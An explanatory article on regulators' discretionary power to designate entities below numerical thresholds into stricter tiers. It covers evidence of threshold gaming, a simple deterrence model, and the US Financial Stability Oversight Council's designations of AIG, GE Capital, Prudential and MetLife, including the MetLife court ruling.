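# Discretionary designation: regulators' power to put entities below a numerical trigger into a stricter tier

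## Why numerical triggers are avoided, and what a designation power adds

Discretionary designation is a regulator's power to decide, case by case, that a company, bank, farm or product must meet stricter duties even though it has not reached the number that triggers them automatically. US banking and water law include such powers, as do the European Union's rules for large digital platforms and its law on artificial intelligence. These powers supplement numerical thresholds, which are far more common but can be avoided by anyone who knows the threshold and stays just below it.

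*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that subjects entities to more regulatory scrutiny when some quantity exceeds a fixed value. The fixed value is the trigger, and the heavier duties above it make up the stricter tier. Lawmakers have attached triggers to bank assets, platform users, livestock numbers and training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Numerical triggers are attractive because they are easy to check and entities know in advance which tier they will be in. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides them into only two categories.

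Under a hypothetical law, only warehouses that store more than 500 tonnes of solvent must keep a fire crew on site and pay for a yearly inspection. An owner whose business calls for 506 tonnes could avoid these requirements in several ways. She could turn away a customer and store 500 tonnes, split the business into two companies with 253 tonnes each, run the stock down in the week of the annual count, or falsely report 500 tonnes. All four are threshold gaming, which means arranging size, structure, timing or reporting to stay below a trigger.

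If enough owners do this, a chart of all warehouses by size will have a pile just below 500 tonnes and a hollow just above. Economists call the pile bunching. They measure it by fitting a smooth curve to the parts of the distribution well away from the threshold, extending the curve across the threshold, and counting how many more entities sit just below it than the curve predicts.

A designation power would let the fire authority apply the stricter rules to a warehouse below the trigger. It could order a 499-tonne warehouse beside a school to keep a fire crew because of the harm a fire there would cause.

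### How much avoidance there is

Real distributions often have the shape of the warehouse chart. One of the clearest measurements comes from public purchasing, where government buyers rather than regulated firms avoid the trigger. Colombian public bodies may use a faster, less competitive procedure when they estimate a contract's value at or below a cutoff, and the cutoff in pesos moves every January with the minimum wage. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, found 49,631 more purchases just below the lower of two cutoffs than would be expected in a smooth distribution. That excess is 86% of all purchases in the last five percent below the cutoff. The cluster moved when the cutoff moved, which a preference for round numbers would not explain. In Chile, the same researchers found no bunching at a cutoff after a 2024 reform had abolished that cutoff.

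Colombian law applies the cutoff to a contract only once, and buyers may enlarge the contract by up to half after awarding it. Of the purchases bunched below the higher cutoff, 46.2% ended up above it.

The most debated case is France, where employers take on new duties at 50 employees, including a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour and, in their main case, 3.4% of GDP. The GDP estimate depends on the firms really having stayed small.

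Many French firms that report 49 employees may have more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, where errors bring heavy fines, and the spike in the number of firms at 49 disappeared. It appeared only in the headcounts that employers declared on their tax returns, where a wrong figure brings no tax penalty. The share of firms declaring fewer workers than the payroll showed rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Under-reporting also let firms avoid works councils. The proportion of firms with an active council, or an election for one under way, jumped from around 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49. A regulator facing this kind of gaming needs better data more than a designation power, because the firm has already crossed the trigger and only has to be counted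 correctly.

Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant normally enters the stricter tier when its "potential to emit" a pollutant reaches 100 tons a year. This figure is an engineering estimate in the plant's permit, based on its equipment, its pollution controls and any limits on its operating hours. In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) report preliminary results from more than 46,000 facilities that show substantial bunching below the threshold. They describe the estimate as hard, though not impossible, to manipulate.

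Firms do not always bunch below a threshold, however. *Adults in the room?* (2023) examined small firms that could forgo an audit if they stayed under certain size limits, and found no bunching just below the revenue limit. Presumably, avoiding an audit was not worth much trouble.

Entities already in the stricter tier can also avoid its rules by dropping below the trigger, if the law lets them move back out. *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026) reports that since January 2, 2026, US plants in the stricter tier for toxic air pollutants can again reclassify into the lighter one. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker* describes the concern that a plant whose controls have pushed its emissions well below the trigger could then switch to weaker controls, or run the old ones less often, and let its emissions rise to just under the trigger.

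Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, gives a good reason not to treat all such avoidance as waste. A firm that cuts its output to stay exempt does more harm per unit, because no rule restrains it, but it also makes fewer units. Output under regulation usually does some harm too, so a firm's incentive to drop below the line can be either too weak or too strong from society's point of view. An owner who really stores 500 tonnes instead of 506 has made the neighbourhood slightly safer, but one who still stores 506 and writes "500" on the form has not.

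### Three ways to add judgment to a number

Legislators have combined numerical triggers with regulators' judgment in three main designs. A residual designation power keeps the trigger but also lets the regulator designate entities below it. The Federal Reserve has such a power over mid-sized US banks, environmental authorities have one over livestock farms, and the European Commission has one over digital platforms and another over AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the trigger for AI models in the EU's AI Act as a presumption that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". A presumption is rebuttable when the entity can escape it by proving that the conclusion is wrong in its own case.

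With an override, by contrast, a formula combines several measurements into a score that assigns the entity to a tier, and supervisors may depart from the result, as they may when they score the world's largest banks. Supervisors start from the score each bank already has, so the size of any departure is visible.

Some tiers have no automatic entry. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of financial regulators, can place a nonbank financial company such as an insurer under Federal Reserve supervision, but no level of assets puts a company there by itself. Bunching in the ordinary sense cannot arise under a designation-only tier, because there is no threshold to stay below, though it can return if the regulator publishes a number for choosing which companies to examine. A company can still change its business to look less dangerous, which is sometimes what the regulator wants.

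Choosing among these designs is a version of an old problem in legal theory, the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a requirement to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by whether the law gets its content before or after people act. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody must work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each person must interpret them before acting and an adjudicator must then apply them to what the person did.

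In the warehouse case, setting a good number requires someone to study solvent fires, pick 500 tonnes and defend the choice against people who prefer 300 or 800. A standard such as "a warehouse that seriously endangers its neighbours must keep a fire crew" is quick to draft, but a thousand owners later pay lawyers to find out whether it applies to them. Kaplow adds that where people can more easily work out how a rule applies, their conduct is more likely to reflect the rule than a standard whose content is settled only after they act.

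Adding a residual power below a numerical trigger seems to be an attempt to combine the ease of a rule with the accuracy of a standard. The rule sorts most cases with little effort, and the regulator applies the standard only to the few that the number misclassifies. But even if the regulator examines only three warehouses a year, every owner below the 500-tonne trigger has to wonder whether hers will be one of them.

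A drawback of clear rules is that they make it easier for firms to stay just inside the limit. He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated markets of 80 artificial firms that learn strategies by trial and error. Under a vague rule, 36.7% of the firms ended up just inside the legal limit, compared with 41.1% under a precise, machine-readable rule. Adding two safeguards, without raising the expected number of audits, lowered the share to 38.0%. The safeguards were some randomness in who is audited and a power for the regulator to intervene when a firm within the limit appears to be causing harm.

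The backstop is reasonably similar to a designation power, and it reduced harm more than the randomness did. In He's simulation, removing the backstop raised the measure of consumer harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness instead raised it to 0.179. The data and the payoffs that drive the firms are invented, so the simulation is evidence that a backstop can reduce clustering under plausible assumptions, but not of how large the reduction would be in a real industry. Even in the simulation, most of the clustering remained.

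### Designation for risk and designation for avoidance

A regulator may designate an entity below a numerical trigger for two different reasons. A warehouse, for example, may be dangerous, or its owner may have split her company in two to escape the law. Most designation powers are based on the first reason. They direct the regulator to look at the entity's size, connections, customers or capabilities, regardless of why it is below the trigger.

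This makes a risk-based power poorly suited to stopping gaming. It can apply to a warehouse that never held close to 500 tonnes and whose owner never tried to avoid the trigger, yet not to a blatant avoider whose 500 tonnes sit in an empty field. And an owner who really does cut her stock may also reduce the danger that would have justified designating her.

A power aimed at proven avoidance would fit the problem better, but avoidance is hard to prove. Bunching is measured across a whole group, so although about six in seven of the purchases just below the lower cutoff in Colombia were excess, that figure doesn't show which ones. To act against one firm, a regulator needs evidence specific to that firm, such as an internal memo, a split with no business purpose, or a stock level that dips every year in the week of the count. False reports are easier to prove because an independent record,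 such as the French payroll data, can directly contradict a firm's figure.

### A small model of deterrence

A toy model can illustrate how likely designation must be before it changes anyone's behaviour. Its numbers are made up, not estimates for any real industry.

Suppose a firm's best size, ignoring the stricter tier, is d units above the trigger. It can stay there and bear the stricter tier's burden, C, or shrink to the trigger and lose k·d², where k measures how costly shrinking is. The distance is squared because a firm near its best size typically loses almost nothing by giving up its least profitable customer, but loses more with each further cut.

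Without a designation power, the firm shrinks whenever k·d² is less than C. Now let the regulator designate firms below the trigger with probability p. A firm that shrinks pays k·d² for certain and, with probability p, bears the burden anyway, so its expected cost is k·d² + pC. If it stays above the trigger it pays C. It therefore shrinks whenever

k·d² < (1 − p)C.

If C = 100 and k = 1, every firm up to 10 units above the trigger shrinks when the regulator has no designation power. With a designation probability, p, of 0.2, firms up to 8.9 units above it still shrink. If natural sizes are spread evenly above the trigger, that deters only about a tenth of the firms that would otherwise shrink. Halving the range to 5 units takes a probability of 0.75, because the range varies with the square root of what firms gain by shrinking, so the regulator must remove three quarters of that gain.

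Delay makes this worse because the firm stays in the lighter tier while the regulator investigates. If the burden accrues evenly over some period and a designated firm carries it for only half of that period, designation costs the firm C/2 instead of C. A 0.2 probability of designation then has the same expected cost as a 0.1 probability without delay.

| Probability of designation | Firms shrink from up to (duties for the whole period) | Firms shrink from up to (duties for half the period) |
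|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 units | 10 units |
| 0.2 | 8.9 units | 9.5 units |
| 0.5 | 7.1 units | 8.7 units |
| 0.75 | 5 units | 7.9 units |
| 1 | 0 units | 7.1 units |

The bottom row shows that when designation always comes but comes halfway through, firms up to 7.1 units above the trigger still find it worthwhile to shrink. Even certain designation does not remove the incentive to shrink if it comes late, at least where the law cannot impose the burden retroactively.

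The distinction between risk and avoidance also affects deterrence. A firm designated for risk has broken no rule, so the regulator has little basis for doing more than putting it in the stricter tier. A law against proven avoidance could add a penalty. With an extra penalty of 100 and p still at 0.2, the firm shrinks only if d² is below 60, which reduces the range from 8.9 units to 7.7. The range also depends heavily on k. If a firm can avoid the trigger by typing a different number on a form, k might be 0.01 instead of 1. With no chance of designation, firms up to 100 units above the line would then avoid the trigger, and a designation probability of 0.75 would only reduce that range to 50 units.

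Garicano and colleagues use a similar model. They also solve for the marginal firm, which is indifferent between stopping at the threshold and growing past it at a cost. In their version, managers differ in ability, the cost has a fixed part and a part that rises with each worker, and wages adjust across the economy. Firms then fall into three groups: those that would be small anyway, those that stop at the threshold, and those productive enough to bear the cost and grow past it. Ozaltun and colleagues fit a similar model to the Clean Air Act data and estimate that the smallest plant to accept the stricter tier has a potential to emit of about 124 tons, against a trigger of 100. The 24-ton gap is only a rough counterpart to the 10 units in the illustration, because the stricter duties also shrink the plants that accept them.

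Neither model contains a regulator with discretion. The toy model adds one by treating p as a known constant, the same for every firm, which is its least realistic assumption. Real firms have to guess p from a handful of past decisions. If a regulator has never used its power, a firm could reasonably put p close to zero, whatever the statute allows.

### What the discretion costs

Dropping that assumption reveals the drawbacks of a designation power, the first of which is that it makes regulation less predictable. An owner with 480 tonnes used to know that she was outside the stricter tier. Now she faces an expected burden of pC without knowing p, and she may hire lawyers, hold back from expanding or accept a higher interest rate on her loans, even if she is never designated. Avoiders also have trouble estimating p, and if they guess too low, the power fails to deter them but still worries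 owners who aren't trying to avoid the stricter tier.

Designation also raises a problem of fair procedure. A trigger applies to a whole class, and legislators or regulators normally set it in general terms before anyone knows exactly whom it will cover. A designation singles out one company, which will reasonably want notice, access to the evidence, a chance to answer, written reasons and court review. These steps take months or years. In the model, delay weakens designation, so a regulator often can't strengthen procedure without weakening deterrence. But if the regulator decides quickly and gives thin reasons, a court may overturn the decision.

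Discretion also carries a risk of capture, where a regulator uses it in the interest of the firms it oversees, or of politicians acting for them. *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation* studies the opposite power to designation, a regulator's freedom to exempt individual firms. Such exemptions can raise welfare when they go to firms for which cutting pollution is unusually expensive, but this result assumes a fully informed and benevolent regulator. A captured one can grant exemptions that allow inefficiently high pollution. Declining to designate a company has much the same effect as exempting it, and is harder to spot, because a regulator that never opens a case has no decision to publish or defend. For a well-connected firm, p may be zero while its rivals face 0.2 or more. A fixed numerical trigger leaves less room to favour a single company, although companies can still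 lobby over where the legislature sets it.

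## The US Financial Stability Oversight Council and its four company designations

After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created a stricter tier for financial companies whose failure could damage the wider economy. A bank holding company, meaning a company that controls a bank, entered this tier automatically when its assets reached $50 billion. Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion in 2018, according to notes in the US Code. An insurer, finance company or other nonbank enters only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) votes to put that company there.

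According to FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Final Determination Regarding MetLife, Inc* (2014), the insurer MetLife had $909 billion in assets in September 2014, about 18 times the trigger for banks at the time, but was still outside the stricter tier. Total assets are a poor guide to how dangerous an insurer is, however. About $319 billion of MetLife's assets were in separate accounts, where customers rather than the insurer generally bear the investment gains and losses. In *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012), FSOC similarly argued for deciding case by case because nonbanks and the threats they pose vary too much for any formula to settle the matter.

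### How section 113 works

The Council has ten voting members and is chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The other nine are the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert whom the President appoints, according to the National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation*. (A SIFI, or "systemically important financial institution", is the common name for a company in the stricter tier.) A few state regulators also attend without a vote.

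The Council's power over individual nonbanks comes from section 113 of the Act, which appears in the US Code as *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011). A company is eligible only if financial activities account for at least 85% of its revenue or 85% of its assets. The Council must also find either that the company's "material financial distress" could threaten US financial stability (the distress ground) or that its size, connections or mix of business could do so even if the company is healthy (the activities ground). The Council relied on the distress ground for all four companies it designated.

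The distress ground is broad because the Council doesn't have to show that the company is likely to fail. In MetLife's case, the Council explained that it assumes the company is in imminent danger of insolvency or default while the rest of the industry is also under strain, and considers what damage could follow. The Act lists ten factors to consider, including the company's leverage, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a lender, its reliance on short-term funding and how heavily other agencies already regulate it. The Council must also consider any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate, and the Act sets no weight or minimum for any factor. If the Council still can't tell whether a company is dangerous, the law lets it ask the Federal Reserve to examine the company.

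The procedure has fixed deadlines once the Council formally proposes a designation:

1. The Council sends the company a written notice that explains its reasons.
2. The company has 30 days to ask for a hearing, and the Council must schedule it within another 30. The company can submit written arguments, but only the Council can decide whether to hear it in person.
3. The Council announces its final decision within 60 days of the hearing, again with written reasons. At least two thirds of the voting members then serving must support designation, and the Treasury Secretary must be one of them.
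4. The company has 30 days to sue. The court may ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which tests the Council's reasoning without letting judges substitute their own view of the risk. Even so, a federal court struck down MetLife's designation in 2016.

In an emergency, two thirds of the members can waive or shorten the steps before the final decision, but they must tell the company within 24 hours and let it request a hearing afterwards.

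The Council must also review each designation at least once a year and rescind it if the company no longer meets the legal standard. Rescinding a designation takes the same two-thirds vote, including the Treasury Secretary's. The Secretary can therefore block any designation, or keep a company in the tier even if every other member wants to release it, and is an obvious person to lobby for that reason.

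### Companies that try to escape

A nonbank could try to escape designation by deliberately failing the 85% test. Suppose a group earns 90% of its revenue from insurance and lending and holds 90% of its assets in those businesses. If it buys enough hotels to bring both figures down to 80%, it is no longer a "nonbank financial company", so the Council can't designate it in the ordinary way. Section 113(c), the anti-evasion clause, still lets the Council place the group's financial activities, but not its hotels, under Federal Reserve supervision.

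Using this clause is harder than making an ordinary designation. The Council must find that the company is organised or operates to evade the Act, and that its financial activities *would* threaten stability, whereas an ordinary designation requires only that they *could*. The Council must then report its reasons to Congress. A company designated under the clause has the same duties as any other designated company, with no extra penalty for the evasion, so the clause does little to deter a company that thinks it has a fair chance of succeeding. None of the four designations relied on the clause.

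Section 117 can keep banks in the tier after they give up their status as bank holding companies. It covers those that had at least $50 billion in assets on January 1, 2010 and had taken part in the Capital Purchase Program, through which the government bought shares in banks during the crisis. If one of them stops being a bank holding company, whatever its reason, the Act treats it as if the Council had designated it. The company can appeal to the Council, but it stays in the tier unless it wins. Zions Bancorporation, a banking group based in Utah, merged its holding company into its bank in 2018 and won such an appeal.

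Section 117 doesn't cover banks that stayed out of the rescue program. When the Council was drafting its rules, some commenters asked it to automatically review any foreign banking group that reorganised and gave up its US holding company status to avoid new capital requirements. The Council declined to make these reviews automatic. It noted that a foreign bank with a US branch would remain under Federal Reserve supervision, but one with only a nonbank financial business there might escape that supervision, whatever its size, unless the Council designated it.

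### The 2012 screen

The Act does not specify which companies the Council should examine first, so in 2012 the Council adopted a three-stage process. The first stage was a numerical screen. A company moved to the second stage if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other thresholds.

| Measure | Level |
|---|---|
| Total assets (required) | $50 billion |
| Credit default swaps on the company, which pay out if it defaults | $30 billion |
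| Liabilities on the company's own derivatives | $3.5 billion |
| Total debt | $20 billion |
| Leverage | Assets of 15 times equity |
| Debt due within a year | 10% of assets |

In the second stage, the Council's staff used public data and information from other regulators to assess how vulnerable the company was to failing and how much harm its failure could do. The company received no formal notice until the third stage, when it had at least 30 days to submit material and the Council collected information from it directly. The Council could propose a designation only after that. It refused requests to weigh the costs and benefits of each designation, arguing that cost was not among the factors in the Act.

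The Council also reserved the right to examine any company that did not meet the numerical thresholds. It explained that the screen could miss unusual risks and that some of the necessary data didn't exist. Advisers to hedge funds and private equity funds, for example, would not start filing detailed reports until June 2012. Some commenters welcomed this, while others complained that it would create uncertainty.

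Two details of the screen made it harder to game. The Council planned to apply it every quarter where it had the data, so a company could not avoid it by shrinking for one day a year. The Council could also consider separate funds together if the same adviser managed them and their investments were nearly identical, which limited what an adviser could gain by splitting one fund in two.

More importantly, crossing the screen led only to an examination. The toy model from the previous section can be adapted to show how much this matters. Let q be the probability that the Council eventually designates a company above the screen, and p the probability for one below it. A company that stays above expects to bear a burden of qC, so it shrinks only if

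k·d² < (q − p)C.

With C = 100 and k = 1, as before, companies up to 10 units above an automatic trigger shrink. If the Council eventually designates one in ten of the companies above the screen and none below, only those up to 3.2 units above it shrink. If it also designates one in twenty of those below, the range falls to 2.2 units. These probabilities are invented, but a published screen should cause much less bunching than an automatic trigger at the same level, even if the regulator rarely designates companies below it.

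### The four companies

The Council designated three insurers and one lender. FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (2013) records the votes on AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding Prudential Financial, Inc* (2013) records the vote on Prudential, and FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2014) record the vote on MetLife.

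| Company | Designated | Vote | Left the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 8, 2013 | Unanimous | September 2017, by Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 8, 2013 | 9–0, one recusal | June 2016, by Council vote |
| Prudential | September 19, 2013 | 7–2, one recusal | October 2018, by Council vote |
| MetLife | December 18, 2014 | 9–1 | March 2016, by court ruling |

AIG was the easiest case to make because the government had already rescued it in 2008. FSOC's *Basis of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Final Determination* (2013) sets out how a new failure might spread. Many of AIG's life insurance and annuity customers could withdraw cash early. If they feared that AIG was failing, they might do so in large numbers, and AIG would have to sell corporate bonds and other assets that are hard to sell quickly. These sales would push down prices and hurt other firms with similar holdings,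 and customers of other insurers might start withdrawing too. AIG's trading partners and investors would also lose money, and the Council thought their combined losses could destabilise markets even if each lost little. AIG did not contest the designation.

GE Capital's weakness was its funding. It had borrowed $43 billion through commercial paper, short-term debt that companies must keep renewing, and was the largest participant in that market. Money market funds held much of this paper. According to FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016), the Council had worried that GE Capital's distress could push some of those funds below their promised value of $1 a share. Investors might then withdraw from other funds, and banks that relied on the same short-term markets would lose funding. GE Capital did not ask for a hearing either.

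Prudential opposed its designation in writing and in person, and lost. MetLife also opposed designation. It submitted more than 21,000 pages, and its representatives met the Council's staff 12 times in the year before the Council formally proposed to designate it. The Council had told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under consideration, and reached a final decision 17 months later. The statutory deadlines covered only the last three and a half months, because they don't start until the Council proposes a designation. The Council based its decision to designate MetLife on the company's importance in financial markets and its links to other financial firms through its insurance products and capital-market business.

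### The dissents

Two members voted against designating Prudential: Edward DeMarco, the acting head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and Roy Woodall, the independent insurance expert. John Huff, the state insurance commissioners' non-voting representative, also objected.

They mainly argued that the Council had treated life insurance policies like bank deposits. A panicked depositor can move her money at no cost, but a policyholder who cashes in early often pays a surrender charge and tax, and gives up her family's death benefit. Prudential's contracts let it delay many payments, and regulators could halt withdrawals. Woodall complained that the Council had assumed all Prudential's insurance subsidiaries would fail simultaneously, followed by a "lightning, bank-style run", without data or models showing how this would seriously damage the economy. DeMarco pointed out that no large financial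 institution had more than a minimal part of its equity at risk in Prudential. Woodall thought that if the sum of many small exposures was enough to justify designation, any company above a certain size would qualify.

The Council answered, as it had explained in AIG's case, that fees and taxes might not stop people from withdrawing their money if they believed their insurer was about to collapse. There was little evidence either way, since no insurer as large as Prudential had failed. DeMarco noted that withdrawals across the industry had stayed contained even in 2008, but the government rescued AIG that year, which may be part of the reason customers stayed calm.

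The dissenters also objected to the remedy. DeMarco worried that Prudential would face different capital rules from almost all its competitors. He preferred an activities-based approach, in which the Council would use its power under section 120 of the Act to recommend new standards for a risky product or practice across the industry. Woodall feared that the law would force the Federal Reserve to apply bank-style capital minimums to an insurer. He also complained that the Council had not identified any activity that Prudential should change, which left the company with little guidance on how to become safe enough to leave the tier.

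Woodall objected partly on grounds of fairness. In July 2013, before Prudential's hearing, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, had named Prudential a globally important insurer, apparently with US agreement. Woodall worried that this had preempted the Council's own process.

Woodall cast the only vote against MetLife's designation, and Adam Hamm, a non-voting member and state insurance commissioner, also opposed it. Their repeated objections could reflect a better understanding of insurance or sympathy for the industry, and outsiders can't easily tell which. DeMarco had voted against an earlier designation, but Melvin Watt, his successor at the housing agency, voted to designate MetLife.

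### Life in the tier, and the way out

A designated company must register with the Federal Reserve within 180 days under section 114 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The Federal Reserve supervises the whole group and sets stricter standards for it, which can include capital and liquidity requirements, limits on leverage and short-term debt, and a plan for winding the company up if it fails. The Act also requires the Council, when recommending standards, to avoid sharp jumps in the requirements after small changes in a company's risk. Avoiding such jumps would weaken the incentive to stay just outside the tier, although designation is still all or nothing.

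The standards could take a long time to arrive. The Federal Reserve issued its final order for GE Capital, *Application of Enhanced Prudential Standards and Reporting Requirements* (2015), two years after the designation. By then GE had announced plans to shrink the business, but the Federal Reserve was still legally required to apply the standards, as its governor Daniel Tarullo explained in *Opening Statement by Governor Daniel K. Tarullo*. Less than a year after the order, the Council released GE Capital, which had cut its assets by more than half and moved away from short-term funding. The vote was unanimous, according to Cadwalader's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation Of GE Capital* (2016). Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation "a two-way process" in American Banker's *GE Capital No Longer a Systemic Threat*.

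AIG's release was much more contentious. Turner (2017), in *FSOC rescinds AIG's SIFI designation*, reports a vote of six to three with one recusal. Watt, Richard Cordray of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Martin Gruenberg of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation voted against. The six supporters were exactly two thirds of those voting, so AIG would have stayed in the tier if one of them had switched.

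FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* gives two kinds of reason for releasing AIG. First, AIG had reduced its debt, derivatives and total assets, and had sold large businesses in aircraft leasing and mortgage insurance. Second, the Council had changed its analysis. After looking again at what discourages policyholders from cashing in their policies and how customers had behaved in the past, it concluded that forced asset sales by AIG posed no significant risk to markets. The dissenters had made a similar argument about Prudential four years earlier. Gelzinis (2017), in *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake*, objected that AIG was not fundamentally different from the company the Council had designated in 2013.

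The timing suggests that politics mattered too. AIG told the Council on November 1, 2016 that it would not contest its designation. In July 2017, after a new president had taken office and his Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had become the Council's chair, AIG asked the Council to rescind the designation, and the Council did so within three months. AIG's business had changed since 2013, so politics can't be the whole explanation, but the company clearly thought its chances had improved.

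Prudential waited longer to be released. The Council reviewed its designation in 2014 and voted to keep it. A later annual review began in May 2016 and ended in October 2018, when the Council removed the designation. In an explanation quoted in RegReport's *Council whittles down again 'systemically important' non-bank financial companies with Prudential de-designation* (2018), the Council again cited both its own analysis of the company and changes since 2013.

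Prudential was the last nonbank to remain designated. CIGFO, a group of inspectors general who oversee the financial regulators, found in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the Council selected no company for possible designation between December 2019 and July 2024. The Council's designations committee did not meet during that period, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council had meanwhile replaced the 2012 guidance twice, and FSOC (2026) proposes a third replacement.

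### Was any of this threshold gaming?

None of the four companies had kept its size just below a threshold. All were among the largest in their industries, and MetLife was far above the 2012 screen's $50 billion threshold. AIG and Prudential were outside the automatic tier because they were insurers, not bank holding companies. GE Capital owned US banks without counting as a bank holding company, but it had that structure well before Congress created the stricter tier.

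MetLife was a bank holding company, and therefore automatically in the stricter tier, until February 2013, when it gave up that status after selling its bank's deposits. Section 117 did not keep it in the tier because it had declined money from the Capital Purchase Program. Its insurance business, by far the larger part of the company, did not change. Five months after MetLife gave up the status, the Council told it that it was being considered for designation.

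MetLife left the tier by actually giving up its banking business, not by misreporting a figure, but this did little to reduce the risks that the Council later cited. The Council could respond without proving that MetLife had meant to evade anything, because it only had to show that the company's distress could threaten the financial system. This is an advantage of a risk-based power over an anti-evasion clause. The Council designated MetLife 22 months after it left the tier, but a court overturned the designation 15 months later.

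## The MetLife judgment and the changes to the Council's guidance

MetLife sued the Council in 2015, and Rosemary Collyer, a federal district judge in Washington, rescinded the designation in March 2016. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) found that the Council had departed from its own published guidance on two points without admitting it, and had wrongly refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The Council rewrote the guidance in 2019 and 2023 and proposed another revision in 2026. The 2023 version and the 2026 proposal each reverse the preceding version on most of the questions she raised.

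### What the court could decide

Under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, Collyer had to uphold the designation, even if she disagreed with it, as long as the Council had considered the relevant factors and explained its decision rationally. An agency must also follow its own published policies or explain why it is changing them. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

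MetLife first argued that the Council couldn't designate it because foreign insurance did not count as a financial activity under the Act. More than 30% of its assets and 25% of its revenue were foreign, so on this reading it failed both of the 85% tests. Collyer rejected the argument, partly because the Act counts all assets "related to" financial activities, and MetLife's foreign subsidiaries clearly met that description. The Council also pointed out that MetLife had taken the opposite position in 2000, when it certified that the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial business so that it could register as a financial holding company. If MetLife had won this point, a large insurer could have escaped ordinary designation by expanding abroad.

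### Vulnerability to distress

In its 2012 guidance, the Council sorted the Act's ten factors into six categories. It planned to use a company's size, its connections to other firms, and how easily others could replace its services to assess how much damage the company's distress would do. It planned to use the other three categories, which were leverage, reliance on short-term funding and existing regulation, to assess how vulnerable the company was to distress.

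When it designated MetLife, however, the Council assumed the company was in distress and used all six categories only to assess the resulting damage. It did not assess how likely that distress was. The Council's lawyers insisted throughout the case that the guidance had always meant this. At the oral hearing they added that, even if the guidance had changed, there was a good reason for it, because MetLife's approach would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard. Collyer answered that the Council could not have explained a change it denied making.

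Her finding that the two positions were inconsistent was well supported. She also read the guidance as a commitment to evaluate the likelihood of distress, mainly because of a sentence describing highly leveraged companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable". That inference is weaker, because a regulator can check whether a company has a lot of debt without estimating its chance of failure. But the Council had denied that it needed to assess vulnerability in any form, so a narrower reading would probably have led to the same result.

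Collyer did not hold that the Act itself requires the Council to assess the likelihood of distress. The Council could have avoided defeat on this point by announcing a new policy and defending it.

### Losses without estimates

The second departure concerned the meaning of a "threat to the financial stability of the United States". Under the 2012 guidance, a threat existed only if the harm to the financial system would be "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". Collyer found that the Council had added up other firms' exposures to MetLife and then assumed that the damage would be this severe.

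Investors held $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements, contracts under which an insurer takes in a lump sum and repays it with interest. The Council wrote that these investors "could sustain losses", but did not say how large the losses might be or what would happen next. Judge Collyer listed more than a dozen places where the Council had used this phrase or a similar one without giving a figure.

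The Council also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from its total. Suppose a bank has lent an insurer $100 million and holds $100 million of bonds that the insurer pledged as security. If the insurer defaults, the bank can sell the bonds and may lose almost nothing, but the Council's method would still count the full $100 million. The Council argued that a rush to sell the collateral could push down bond prices and hurt other owners of similar bonds. Collyer thought this danger belonged under forced asset sales and should not be counted under direct losses as well, and the Council had not estimated either one.

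Her criticism resembles Roy Woodall's complaint about the Prudential designation. The Council could have given a range of losses under stated assumptions, even though no regulator can forecast a panic precisely, and its own definition of a threat seemed to call for an estimate of this kind.

### The cost of designation

MetLife claimed that designation would cost it billions of dollars, which would force it to raise prices and leave some markets, and might weaken the company. The Council repeated its 2012 position that the Act did not require it to weigh costs. It also argued that the costs of future rules were not yet relevant, because the Federal Reserve had not written the rules for designated insurers.

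Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had to consider cost when deciding whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary". The word "appropriate" also appears in Section 113, which requires the Council to consider any other "risk-related factors" that it "deems appropriate". Collyer reasoned that cost was related to risk because a heavy burden could make MetLife more likely to fail, and the 2012 guidance treated vulnerability to failure as one of the risks to assess. She also objected that the Council had assumed the benefits of rules that did not yet exist while ignoring their costs.

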